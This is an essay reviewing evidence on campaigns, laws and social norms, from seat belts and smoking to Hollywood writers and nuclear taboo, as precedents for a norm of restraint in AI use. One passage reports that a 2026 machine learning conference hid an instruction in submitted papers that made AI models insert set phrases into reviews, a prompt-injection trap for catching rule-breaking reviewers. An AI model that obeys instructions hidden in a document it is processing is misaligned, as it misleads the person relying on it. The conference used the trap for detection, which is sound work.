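Seat belt campaigns are unusually easy to evaluate, because researchers can stand beside a road and count who is wearing a belt. Robertson, Kelley and colleagues (1974), in *A controlled study of the effect of television messages*, tested persuasion on its own in an American community with two separate television cables, a system built for testing advertisements. For nine months, households on one cable saw messages promoting seat belts and households on the other did not. Observers recorded drivers' belt use and licence plates, which the researchers used to match drivers to households. They found no significant difference in belt use between the two groups.

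The drivers used the same roads and lived under the same laws, so little besides the messages could have caused a difference between them. Few later studies of campaigns have had as good a control group. *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety* (Fleischer, 1972) found that a 1971 broadcast campaign also had little effect on seat belt use or attitudes, based on 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews.

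The National Academies' *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign* covers several decades of work by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The table gives some of the overview's before-and-after figures.

| Place and period | What changed | Belt use before | Belt use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland County, Michigan, late 1960s | Local campaign | 18% | 21% |
| United States, 1981–84 | National outreach and education | 11% | 14% |
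| United States, 1984–87 | Belt laws in 31 states | 14% | 42% |
| Australia, 1970s | Belt laws in every state | just over 20% | about 75% |
| Elmira, New York, 1980s | Visible enforcement of an existing law | 49% | 77% |

Seat belt use rose by three percentage points during three years of NHTSA outreach that enlisted doctors, teachers, employers and civic groups, and by 28 points in the next three years. The best result the National Academies found for persuasion was in Sweden, where use reached 36% in 1974 after a three-year campaign that also offered incentives.

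The American outreach may also have made the laws easier to pass, as many people in the field believe. Similarly, a warning about AI increased parents' support for a ban but barely changed what they would pay for a chatbot.

Seat belt laws did not guarantee lasting use either. The CDC, the American public health agency, reported that belt use in New York rose from 16% before the state's law to 57% three months after it took effect, then fell to 46% within another six months. Many early laws let police fine an unbelted driver only if they had stopped the car for another reason. Belt use rose again where police visibly enforced the law, as in Elmira.

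Marist Poll cites a 1985 study for carmakers in which 86% of Americans believed that seat belts saved lives but only 41% said they used them, so ignorance was not the main obstacle. The true share may have been lower, because observers had counted 14% wearing them a year earlier and people tend to exaggerate their good habits.

In 2025, 91.3% of adults in front seats wore a belt, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). New Hampshire is the only state that doesn't require adults to wear belts, and Roos, writing for the History Channel's website, puts use there at 70% in 2020, compared with more than 90% nationally. The gap suggests that belt use depends partly on the law. Most people in New Hampshire still buckle up without facing a fine, but they grew up or drive among people who must wear belts, and their cars beep if they don't. Seventy percent is therefore probably more than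 a country could reach if no state had ever passed a belt law.

Persuasion can still influence some people whom laws have not. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, recruited 218 young adults who did not always wear a seat belt and sent some of them automated text messages for six weeks. By the end, 41% of those who received the messages said they always wore one, compared with 20% of the control group. The results were short-term and self-reported, and they came from a country where wearing a seat belt was already normal.

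Carmakers also tried to change behaviour through design. Some 1974 models would not start until the driver buckled up, and belt use in them reached 60% or more. Drivers hated the device, and within a year Congress repealed the rule that required it. A chatbot that refuses to give students full answers might be as effective and as unpopular.

### Smoking

The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. Campaigns, taxes and bans on indoor smoking all contributed, and researchers have tried to estimate their separate effects.

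Florida launched "truth", the best-known youth campaign against smoking, in 1998, and it went national in 2000. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* describes its advertisements, in which rebellious young people exposed how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes and hid their health effects. The campaign let teenagers refuse cigarettes as an act of defiance.

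*Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* draws on six telephone surveys in Florida, each of 1,800 people aged 12 to 17. Smoking fell while the state's anti-smoking advertising campaign ran. The state then cut funding for its tobacco programme from $78 million to $1 million by 2003, and smoking rose again among those aged 16 and over. The timing suggests that the advertisements worked and that their effect faded without repetition. But the cuts affected the whole programme, not just the advertisements, and the surveys covered only Florida, so other causes are possible.

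The economist Matthew Farrelly and colleagues evaluated the national campaign by comparing areas that received different amounts of advertising. Smoking among American school students fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002, and the researchers attributed about 22% of the fall, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign. Cigarette prices also rose sharply in those years, which would explain some of the rest.

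Results like these are fairly typical of campaigns aimed at young people. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence*, a systematic review, found that most studies of mass media campaigns reported a 20% to 40% reduction in young people's odds of starting to smoke. If ten in every 100 teenagers would otherwise have started, between six and eight would start after such a campaign. Results for adults were less consistent. A later federal campaign may have kept about 348,000 Americans aged 11 to 18 from starting between 2014 and 2016, according to *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*.

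Most of this evidence comes from comparing young people who saw more advertisements with those who saw fewer, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The benefit may also be temporary. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found that students who saw more anti-smoking advertisements in their last year of school were no less likely to have started smoking by 19 or 20.

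A campaign's effect also depends on its message. "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign funded by the tobacco company Philip Morris, told teenagers to make the right choice and did not criticise the industry. An early evaluation found that those who had seen it were, if anything, more open to smoking. This is a reason to be wary of AI companies' advice on responsible use.

The estimated effects of taxes are larger and more consistent. Economists usually find that a 10% rise in cigarette prices reduces consumption by about 4% in rich countries, and by more among young people. A tax that raised the price of a pack from $8 to $10 would therefore reduce smoking by about 10%. Smoke-free workplaces also reduce smoking. In 2002, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz reviewed 26 studies and found that a complete ban reduced the share of employees who smoked by 3.8 percentage points. Those who continued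 smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day.

Smoking gradually became less acceptable. After the US Surgeon General's 1964 report linked it to lung cancer, people could still regard smoking as the smoker's own business. That became harder in the 1980s, when researchers showed that smoke harms people nearby. Non-smokers could now object on their own behalf, and they pressed employers, cities and airlines for bans. The bans sent smokers outdoors, where they looked like a minority, and this made the next ban easier to pass.

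Disapproval of smoking grew over decades, and disapproval and law reinforced each other so closely that nobody can completely separate their effects. Alamar and Glantz tried in 2006, using survey answers about where people thought smoking should be allowed. Across American states, a 10% increase in their measure of disapproval went with about 4% lower cigarette consumption. A 10% price rise has roughly the same effect, which suggests that a norm can matter as much as a tax. But some of the influence could run the other way, since people may disapprove of smoking more where fewer people smoke.

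### Drug advertisements that may have backfired

The US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004, according to *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009). The campaign bought enough advertising to show the average person aged 9 to 18 about two and a half messages a week. Some messages taught young people how to refuse drugs, some suggested sport or other alternatives, and others described the harm that drugs do.

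Congress required an evaluation of the youth anti-drug campaign, and researchers interviewed a national sample of young people four times over nearly five years. The first round included 8,117 people and the last 5,126. Participants watched recent advertisements on a laptop and reported how often they had seen them. *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (Orwin, Cadell and colleagues, 2006) explains that later rounds included a decoy, either an advertisement that had never aired or one meant for parents, to check how reliable these memories were. Participants answered questions about marijuana privately on a touch screen.

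Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths*, found that more than 94% of young people remembered seeing or hearing anti-drug messages every month, but those who remembered more of them were no less likely to use marijuana. They concluded that the campaign was unlikely to have helped and may have done harm.

The evidence of harm comes from following the same people between rounds. At the next interview, 82.3% of non-users who had seen fewer than four advertisements a month said they would definitely avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who had seen at least 12. Young people who saw more advertisements also had weaker anti-drug norms later. Between the third and fourth rounds, they were slightly more likely to start using marijuana, though this result was at the edge of statistical significance.

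Because the advertisements ran nationwide, the researchers had no control group. Teenagers who were about to try marijuana may have paid more attention to messages about it, and adjusting for earlier attitudes and family background can't fully rule this out. Scheier et al. (2011) also analysed the campaign and reported positive effects. The evidence that the campaign failed to reduce drug use is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased drug use.

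Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that repeated warnings may have led teenagers to conclude, reasonably, that many people their age were using marijuana. The evaluation provides some support for this. Young people who saw more of the advertisements later thought marijuana use was more common. Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes the evaluators' view that this perception may be the link between the advertisements and the harm. The perception developed even though about a quarter of the advertising said that most young people don't use drugs or suggested other things to do.

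Thresholds explain how such a message could spread the behaviour it warns against. Suppose a girl would try marijuana once she thought half her classmates had. If she believes 30% have, she abstains. If alarming advertisements raise her estimate to 55%, she may try it, even though her classmates' behaviour hasn't changed.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested a similar idea at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing pieces of fossilised wood. They placed marked pieces along the paths and put up different signs. Visitors stole about 8% of the pieces when the sign was a complaint that many past visitors had taken wood, but less than 2% when it was only a request not to take any.

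A campaign about AI could easily make the same mistake. An advertisement saying that nine in ten students let chatbots write their essays might alarm parents, but it would also tell students who write their own that they are in a small minority. It would reinforce the error of the University of Chicago students who overestimated their peers' AI use. A safer message would describe students who do their own work and explain why they do it.

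The anti-drug campaign did better with parents. Orwin and colleagues found that parents who saw more of its advertisements talked to their children about drugs more and did more enjoyable things with them, but there was little sign that this changed what the children believed or did. Similarly, a campaign that gets parents to talk to their children about chatbots may have no effect on how the children do homework.

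### Student drinking and designated drivers

If people overestimate how common a behaviour is, telling them the true figure should make the behaviour less common. American universities have tested this idea extensively with alcohol, because students tend to think their peers drink more than they do. Some send each student a comparison of their own drinking with the average, while others put the average on posters.

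*Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 70 trials with 44,958 students. The reviewers focused mainly on effects that lasted at least four months. By then, students who had received information about social norms had about 0.9 fewer drinks a week than they otherwise would have, from a starting point of 13.7. The share who had recently drunk heavily on a single occasion fell from about 44% to 41%. Speaking to students individually reduced alcohol problems a little, but poster campaigns did not change how often students drank. The reviewers thought all these effects were too small to matter in practice, and that weaknesses in the trials could have exaggerated them.

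Supporters of the method can fairly reply that the evidence on posters is limited. *New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015) points out that an early version of the review included only three studies of campus-wide marketing. The evidence on individual feedback is far more extensive, but it is still disappointing.

These trials are probably the best test of whether correcting false beliefs could start a norm of restraint in using AI. They suggest that accurate information helps a little at most. A heavy drinker may learn that the average student drinks less, then spend Friday evening with friends who drink as much as he does. He also can't tell from private feedback whether his friends have learned the same thing. Announcing the result of a class vote would let him know that they had, but the alcohol trials don't show how much difference that makes.

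Telling people the average can also lead those below it to do more. In a 2007 experiment on household electricity, families who learned that they used less than their neighbours began to use more. Adding a smiling face to the message, to signal approval, prevented this. A student who learns that her classmates use chatbots twice as often as she does might likewise start using them more, unless the message also makes clear that people respect her for using them less.

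The designated driver campaign had a more modest aim, which was for one person in a group of friends to stay sober and drive the others home. In 1988, the public health researcher Jay Winsten and colleagues at Harvard persuaded Hollywood writers to work this unfamiliar idea into popular television series. Over the next few years, the phrase "designated driver" appeared in more than 160 programmes. In Gallup polls, the share of adults who said that they or their friends chose a designated driver most or all of the time rose from 62% to 72% within about a year.

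Deaths from drunk driving fell as well, but states had recently raised the drinking age to 21, and many had introduced tougher penalties. A 2005 review led by Susan Ditter found too little evidence to say whether promoting designated drivers reduces drunk driving. In the one large campaign it included, more people said they always chose a designated driver, but no fewer said they had driven drunk or ridden with a drunk driver. By comparison, studies of higher drinking ages have typically found about 16% fewer crashes among the affected young drivers.

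The designated driver campaign quickly made a new custom familiar, although its effect on safety is uncertain. It asked one person in each group not to drink for one evening. The others could see whether she kept to this, and they had a selfish reason to care because she was driving them home. A similar custom could work for group projects, with one student agreeing to read every source herself and check what the others had produced with AI. This would do more to protect the quality of the work than to preserve the other students' skills.

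### What campaigns usually achieve

Reviews that cover many kinds of campaign also find modest effects. In 2004, the communication researcher Leslie Snyder and colleagues averaged the results of 48 American health campaigns in the media. The campaigns raised the share of people who changed their behaviour by about eight percentage points in the short term. Seat belt campaigns did better than average, and anti-smoking campaigns did worse. The average may overstate the effect, since organisers are more likely to publish successes.

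In an earlier analysis, Snyder and Mark Hamilton found that campaigns had about three times the effect when they told people that the authorities were enforcing a law. They also found that campaigns were better at getting people to start doing something than to stop. "Write your first draft yourself" might therefore be a better slogan than "stop using ChatGPT".

In 2010, Melanie Wakefield, Barbara Loken and Robert Hornik, who had led the research on the anti-drug campaign, reviewed the evidence in a medical journal. They concluded that mass media campaigns can change behaviour across large populations, especially when people can get the products or services they need and when policies support the change. Campaigns tend to fail when funding is short, when competing advertising is heavy, or when the behaviour is an addictive habit. Most of those obstacles would apply to a campaign against relying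 on AI. Companies constantly advertise chatbots and build them into software that people already use, and few organisations have comparable budgets to discourage their use.

### Staying home during the pandemic

In the early months of Covid-19, people seem to have restrained themselves without being forced to. Customer visits to American businesses fell by about 60% between the start of March 2020 and the middle of April. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) estimated how much of this fall came from stay-at-home orders. It used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count visits to 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries.

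Goolsbee and Syverson attribute about 7 points of the 60-percentage-point fall in visits to businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic to legal restrictions, and most of the rest to individual choice. They compared businesses in the same local area on opposite sides of a border. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had stay-at-home orders, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the Mississippi in Iowa, had none. Visits fell sharply on both sides of such borders, and only slightly more where there was an order. A simple comparison of visits with and without an order suggests that orders cut them by about half, but it also picks up the effect of fear, because governments issued orders as the virus spread, when people were already frightened.

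Other patterns in the data support this estimate. Visits began to fall before most orders took effect. They fell further where more people had died, and customers moved from busy shops to quieter ones. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* lists several other American studies that found little effect from legal orders.

The border method probably misses some of the law's influence. An order in Illinois could have alarmed people in Iowa who watched the same local news, and their response would then be counted as voluntary. Orders also moved shoppers from "nonessential" to "essential" businesses. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied economic growth in 42 countries and got results that varied by method. Death rates were important in some analyses, but the strictness of lockdowns mattered more when they followed countries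 over time. Orders may have affected infections more than they affected shopping. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* cites two studies in which new cases fell by 30% and 37% after American counties imposed lockdowns.

Even if Goolsbee and Syverson are right, voluntary behaviour doesn't necessarily follow a norm. A man who avoids a crowded shop because he fears infection would do so whatever his neighbours thought. If they all stayed at home, the shop would be emptier and safer, giving him more reason to go. Some people surely stayed home out of consideration for others or fear of disapproval, but researchers can't use phone data to distinguish them from people who were only afraid of infection.

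Someone who fears losing her ability to write can protect it by writing without AI, much as a shopper could protect himself from infection by staying home. If many people came to share this fear, they might cut back on AI without any campaign or law. Fear of gradual disempowerment gives people much less reason to cut back, because abstaining doesn't protect the person who abstains.

### How closely AI resembles smoking

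Smoking went from fashionable to faintly shameful within a lifetime, and the powerful tobacco industry lost many of its customers despite fighting the change. People who hope for a norm against AI often cite this encouraging precedent, but several conditions that helped the anti-smoking campaign are missing for AI.

Cigarettes give smokers no advantage over their rivals. A smoker who quits becomes healthier and richer even if all his colleagues keep smoking. Quitting smoking is hard because nicotine is addictive. Quitting AI can be hard even for people who don't crave it, because a student may get lower marks and a freelancer may lose clients.

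People in a restaurant can also see and smell a cigarette, so they can enforce a smoking ban themselves, usually with just a look. Chatbot use is harder to notice because it has no smell and people can do it alone. In this respect it is more like teenage marijuana use, which the most expensive campaign failed to reduce.

Smoking kills roughly half of long-term smokers, and few people now seriously dispute its harm. Advice not to smoke is good for everyone, but the harm from AI depends on how people use it, so telling everyone to avoid it would be bad advice for some. Drunk driving campaigns are a better comparison, because most of them accept that people will drink and object only to driving afterward. A norm against only certain uses of AI would work the same way.

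Second-hand smoke gave non-smokers a reason to object to smoking. Some uses of AI give people a similar reason to object, such as when a friend sends a machine-written apology or a classmate gets better marks by using a chatbot. But people don't feel personally wronged in the same way when a company they don't know automates its invoices.

Raising prices is one of the most reliable ways to reduce smoking, but it would also be hard to do with AI. Most people use free chatbots, so a percentage increase in price would not affect them. A government could tax each use or charge the AI companies, but that would be a rule, and firms would pay the tax whenever AI saved them more than it cost.

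The greatest difference between smoking and AI use may be how quickly the product changes. American smoking took about forty years to fall by half after the Surgeon General's report in 1964, and a cigarette in 2004 still did much the same for a smoker. Chatbots change within months, so if a campaign took even ten years to make people disapprove of using them for essays, people would have to give up a far more capable product than the one available when the campaign began.

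## Whether restraint reaches professions, firms and governments

A norm that only changes what people do at home would do little about gradual disempowerment, which depends mostly on firms and governments. Norms probably have their best chance of reaching organisations through the professions. Doctors and lawyers can lose the licences they need to practise. Academics and journalists don't need a licence, but they share an identity and read one another's work. Hospitals and newspapers also depend on professionals, who can refuse to do something their colleagues would condemn.

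### Academic publishing

Most academic journals let authors use AI but require them to disclose it. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy by January 2025. Nearly all of these policies required disclosure, and only 27 journals banned authors from using AI. AI-written text, which they estimated mainly from word patterns, increased as quickly in journals with a policy as in those without one. He and Bu also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI.

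These policies permit AI, so they gave authors little reason to write without it. The equal growth is therefore weak evidence about whether a norm of restraint could work. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to have an effect. Their estimate of disclosure is more worrying. In early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Some authors may have thought that a grammar check wasn't worth reporting, and the method can't distinguish light editing by AI from writing by AI.

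Mandatory disclosure at submission may work somewhat better. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, found that 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts sent to BMJ Group's medical journals in 2024 disclosed AI use. In surveys, however, 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research.

Peer reviewers, who advise journals and conferences on which papers to accept, often face stricter rules. The American Association for Cancer Research banned reviewers from using AI in 2023. Evanko and Di Natale report in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that the number of reviews flagged as AI-written then fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter. They call this a drop of more than 50%, but their counts imply 26%. The number soon started rising again.

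In 2026, ICML, a leading machine learning conference, tested how well reviewers keep a promise not to use AI. It banned some reviewers from using AI and let others use it to understand papers and polish their reviews. The ban applied only to people who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in every paper telling AI models to include two particular phrases in the review. They caught 506 reviewers using AI after agreeing not to, and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them.

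The trap mainly caught reviewers who gave the paper to a chatbot and pasted in its answer. It was public knowledge for most of the review period, so more reviewers probably broke the rule than were caught. Agarwal and colleagues don't say how many reviewers were under the ban, so the rate of adherence is unknown. But some researchers used AI even though they had volunteered to avoid it and their own papers were at stake.

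A total ban is at least easier to enforce than a partial one. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on 50,156 reviews with different mixtures of human and AI work. This is a problem for norms that allow AI to help with a task but not to do it, the kind supported by the experiments on learning.

### Journalism and law

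Newspapers differ widely in how much they use AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 with Pangram, a detector made by a company where some of the researchers work. It flagged 9.1% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They also found that 186 of 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI use.

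Large newspapers may have stricter standards, as Russell and colleagues suggest, or they may just have more reporters. At the New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 0.7% of news articles but 4.5% of opinion pieces, and many of the flagged opinion pieces were by guests such as senators and chief executives. This gives some support to the explanation that standards are stricter, because guests may never meet the editors and colleagues whose respect a staff reporter needs. News and opinion are different kinds of writing, which could explain part of the gap, but this is still the best evidence from any of these professions that colleagues can keep AI use low.

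Lawyers may generally use AI, but they are responsible for checking what it produces. In 2023, in Mata v. Avianca, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and standing by them when challenged. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects court decisions about such errors from around the world. It had about 712 entries in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it had 2,184. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts the American decisions that involve a lawyer, which rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

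These figures don't show what share of lawyers check their citations. More lawyers use AI each year, and 361 decisions are very few for a country with about 1.3 million lawyers. But conditions for enforcing this norm are close to ideal, because anyone can look up an invented case, the opposing side has a strong reason to do so, and judges can punish the lawyer in public. Yet the errors have continued, despite what Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes were court orders, ethics opinions and training.

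Courts have responded with more formal requirements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. But a lawyer can obey this rule while AI does all of her reasoning, so the rule protects the court from false information but does little to preserve the lawyer's skill.

### The costs of restraint in medicine

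People in publishing and law who avoid AI mainly lose time, but when doctors avoid it, their patients may be worse off. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. For the other half, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether a scan needed one reader or two. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancers between screenings, though chance could explain that difference. A clinic that refused to use AI on principle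 would miss about seven more of every 100 cancers at screening.

The system also reduced how much radiologists had to read, a small example of AI replacing human work, which Kulveit and colleagues fear. But radiologists who opposed it for that reason would have to justify to their patients the cancers missed without it.

Relying on AI may also weaken professionals' skills, a study of colonoscopy suggests. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find polyps. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of patients when working without AI. The doctors examined different patients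 in the two periods, and those in the second were slightly younger. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but something else at the clinics may also have changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, observed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but their performance afterwards did not differ significantly from their starting level. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate, although the two studies counted different growths.

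Even if the Polish estimate is right, it is a poor reason to avoid AI altogether. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Suppose a doctor's rate was 28% before AI arrived, and is now 36% when she uses it and 22% when she doesn't. If she uses AI for half her patients, her average is 29%, a little better than before. Her patients are worse off overall only if she uses it for fewer than about 43% of them.

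A norm of practising regularly without AI might preserve a doctor's skill for days when the system fails. But the patients she examined on practice days would be worse off, so hospitals might do better to have doctors practise on recorded examinations.

### Competition between firms

In medicine, patients' interests can settle an argument about AI, but firms mostly have to consider their rivals. Suppose two firms each make a product for $95 and sell it for $100. One starts using AI, cuts its cost to $85, and lowers its price to $94. It now earns $9 per sale instead of $5. The other firm would lose $1 per sale at that price, so it can keep working without AI only if enough customers will pay at least $1 more for its product. If its rival keeps cutting the price, they may have to pay as much as $10 more.

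Markets for pictures already show some of this pressure. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online marketplace that began to include AI-generated images. Stanford GSB reports that the total number of images soared, the number made by people fell sharply, and buyers preferred the AI images. Goldberg and Lam conclude that AI is likely to crowd out firms that don't use it.

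Something similar happened on Pixiv, a platform for anime and manga artwork. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* followed artists who did not adopt AI as a primary tool. After a popular image generator launched, the illustrators among them posted less, and viewers bookmarked fewer of their pictures. Comic artists were less affected because their images have to match one another in style, which AI did less well, but developers can fix that weakness.

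### Managers as gatekeepers

Competition takes time to drive a firm out of business, and in the meantime people inside it can slow its use of AI. A study of football factories in Pakistan found that workers misled the owners about a technology that would have cut costs, and few factories adopted it. Middle managers could delay AI in a similar way, since they decide how their teams work from day to day.

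*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) studied this possibility with about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each manager watched a two-minute video about AI's effect on productivity, its potential to displace workers, or, in the control group, general facts about AI companies. The productivity video made no difference on average, probably because most managers were already optimistic. The displacement video reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and about two thirds of those who saw it scored below the control group's average.

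The managers responded much more strongly than American parents did when they learned that AI could harm their children's skills. But the parents had to put a price on a real product, whereas the managers only stated their intentions right after the video. They may act differently when they have a short-term target to meet.

The same video also made managers less willing to hire, by 0.2 standard deviations. They seem to have become more cautious about any change, since siding with their staff against AI should have made them want to keep or add people. Managers may therefore delay replacing workers, but this experiment gives little reason to think they would form a norm against it.

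### Will customers pay more for human-made work?

A firm that avoids AI could survive if customers valued its restraint, and many people say they would. In a survey described in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents were willing to pay more for human-made creative work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites experiments in which people thought less of a painting, a piece of music or a headline when they believed AI had made it.

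This preference is much weaker when people spend their own money. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson asked 654 people to judge a short story labeled as written by either a human or AI. Readers rated the story lower when they thought AI had written it, but they were willing to pay just as much to finish it.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Some designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and others said how much they would pay to play one for at least a minute. An AI also designed games on its own. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's designs and 37 cents for people's. Professional designers did no better than the AI, although they had expected their games to sell for 17 cents more.

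Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference. Across the studies, they would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did. Without that information, they couldn't distinguish the AI's games from those designed by people. An important limit of the experiment is that AI also wrote the code for the human designs, so nobody could buy a game made entirely by people. Buyers might also care more about who wrote a novel than about who designed a game they play for a minute.

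Human work outsells AI work on CGTrader, a marketplace where architects, game designers and other professionals buy 3D models. Fortune (2026) reports that one in six models uploaded there is AI-generated, but these make up only 2.6% of sales and $1 in every $90 of revenue. Buyers may want to support human designers, or they may find the AI models less useful. If quality is the reason, human designers' advantage will shrink as AI improves.

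Some brands now advertise their restraint. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* describes Dove's promise never to use AI to create or distort images of women in its advertising, and a Lego campaign with the hashtag #HonestlyItsNotAI. But these brands haven't given up AI altogether. A company can still use AI for work that customers don't see, such as accounting, while keeping it out of advertisements, where they would notice it.

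Any "human-made" label would also need inspectors, because dishonest sellers could put it on AI work. Organic food has legal standards and inspections, and it accounts for about 6% of American food sales. If human-made goods reached a similar share, they could support many artists and craftspeople, but the rest of the market would still go to firms that use AI.

### The Hollywood writers' agreement

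Workers can bind competing firms all at once by bargaining with them as a group. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Many writers already believed that people should write scripts, but a studio that respected this belief on its own could have lost out to studios that didn't.

The agreement that ended the strike covered the major studios together. They could not treat AI output as a writer's work to reduce someone's credit or pay, and they could not require writers to use AI. If a studio gave a writer AI-generated material, it had to tell her. Writers could still use AI themselves if the studio agreed, so the contract protected writers more than it limited their reliance on AI.

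This was a rule, because the guild could take a studio to arbitration for breaking it, but it grew out of a norm. Writers gave up months of income to strike, and any who kept working risked their colleagues' contempt as well as punishment by the union. The guild also met Ostrom's condition of clear membership, because its members, about 11,500 writers, knew whom the strike covered.

The guild has to renegotiate its contract every few years, and a strike would lose much of its force if AI could write scripts that audiences liked as much as those written by people. Workers in other industries are therefore more likely to win such an agreement before AI can do their jobs well, though many may not yet feel they need one at that point.

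### Nuclear weapons and edited embryos

Governments compete too, and no higher authority can easily force them to keep a promise. Still, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but the United States also chose not to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where its enemy had none of its own. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes such decisions partly to a "nuclear taboo", a norm that made leaders see these weapons as unacceptable.

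Others think the nuclear taboo is weaker than it looks. In a 2013 survey experiment, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an attack on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. Many preferred a nuclear strike when told it was much more likely to succeed than a conventional one. Leaders may feel more bound by the taboo than the public does, but the result suggests that it has lasted partly because breaking it has rarely seemed useful.

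The norm against using nuclear weapons also never stopped states from building them. The United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads between them at the height of the Cold War. A state can benefit from nuclear weapons without using them, because they deter enemies, but it gets no such benefit from AI it doesn't use.

Scientists' restraint over editing human embryos is closer to a professional norm. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before the method was safe and had broad public support. Three years later, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him, his university dismissed him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other scientist is publicly known to have done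 the same.

The threat of prison makes it hard to know how much of this restraint comes from the norm. By 2020, at least 75 countries prohibited such pregnancies in some form. Peer pressure also failed in He's case, since several foreign scientists knew of his plans and did not make them public. In 2025, American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos, which will test whether the norm holds when companies have a commercial interest in breaking it.

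Several conditions helped in both cases, and the table compares them with those for an organisation that replaces staff with AI.

| Condition | Using a nuclear weapon | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Replacing staff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders notice? | Immediately | Only if someone talks | Often not |
| What does it gain? | Little in most wars, at great risk | Little, because parents can usually screen embryos instead | Lower costs or faster work every day |
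| Who could do it? | Nine states | Specialised laboratories and clinics | Almost any firm or government office |
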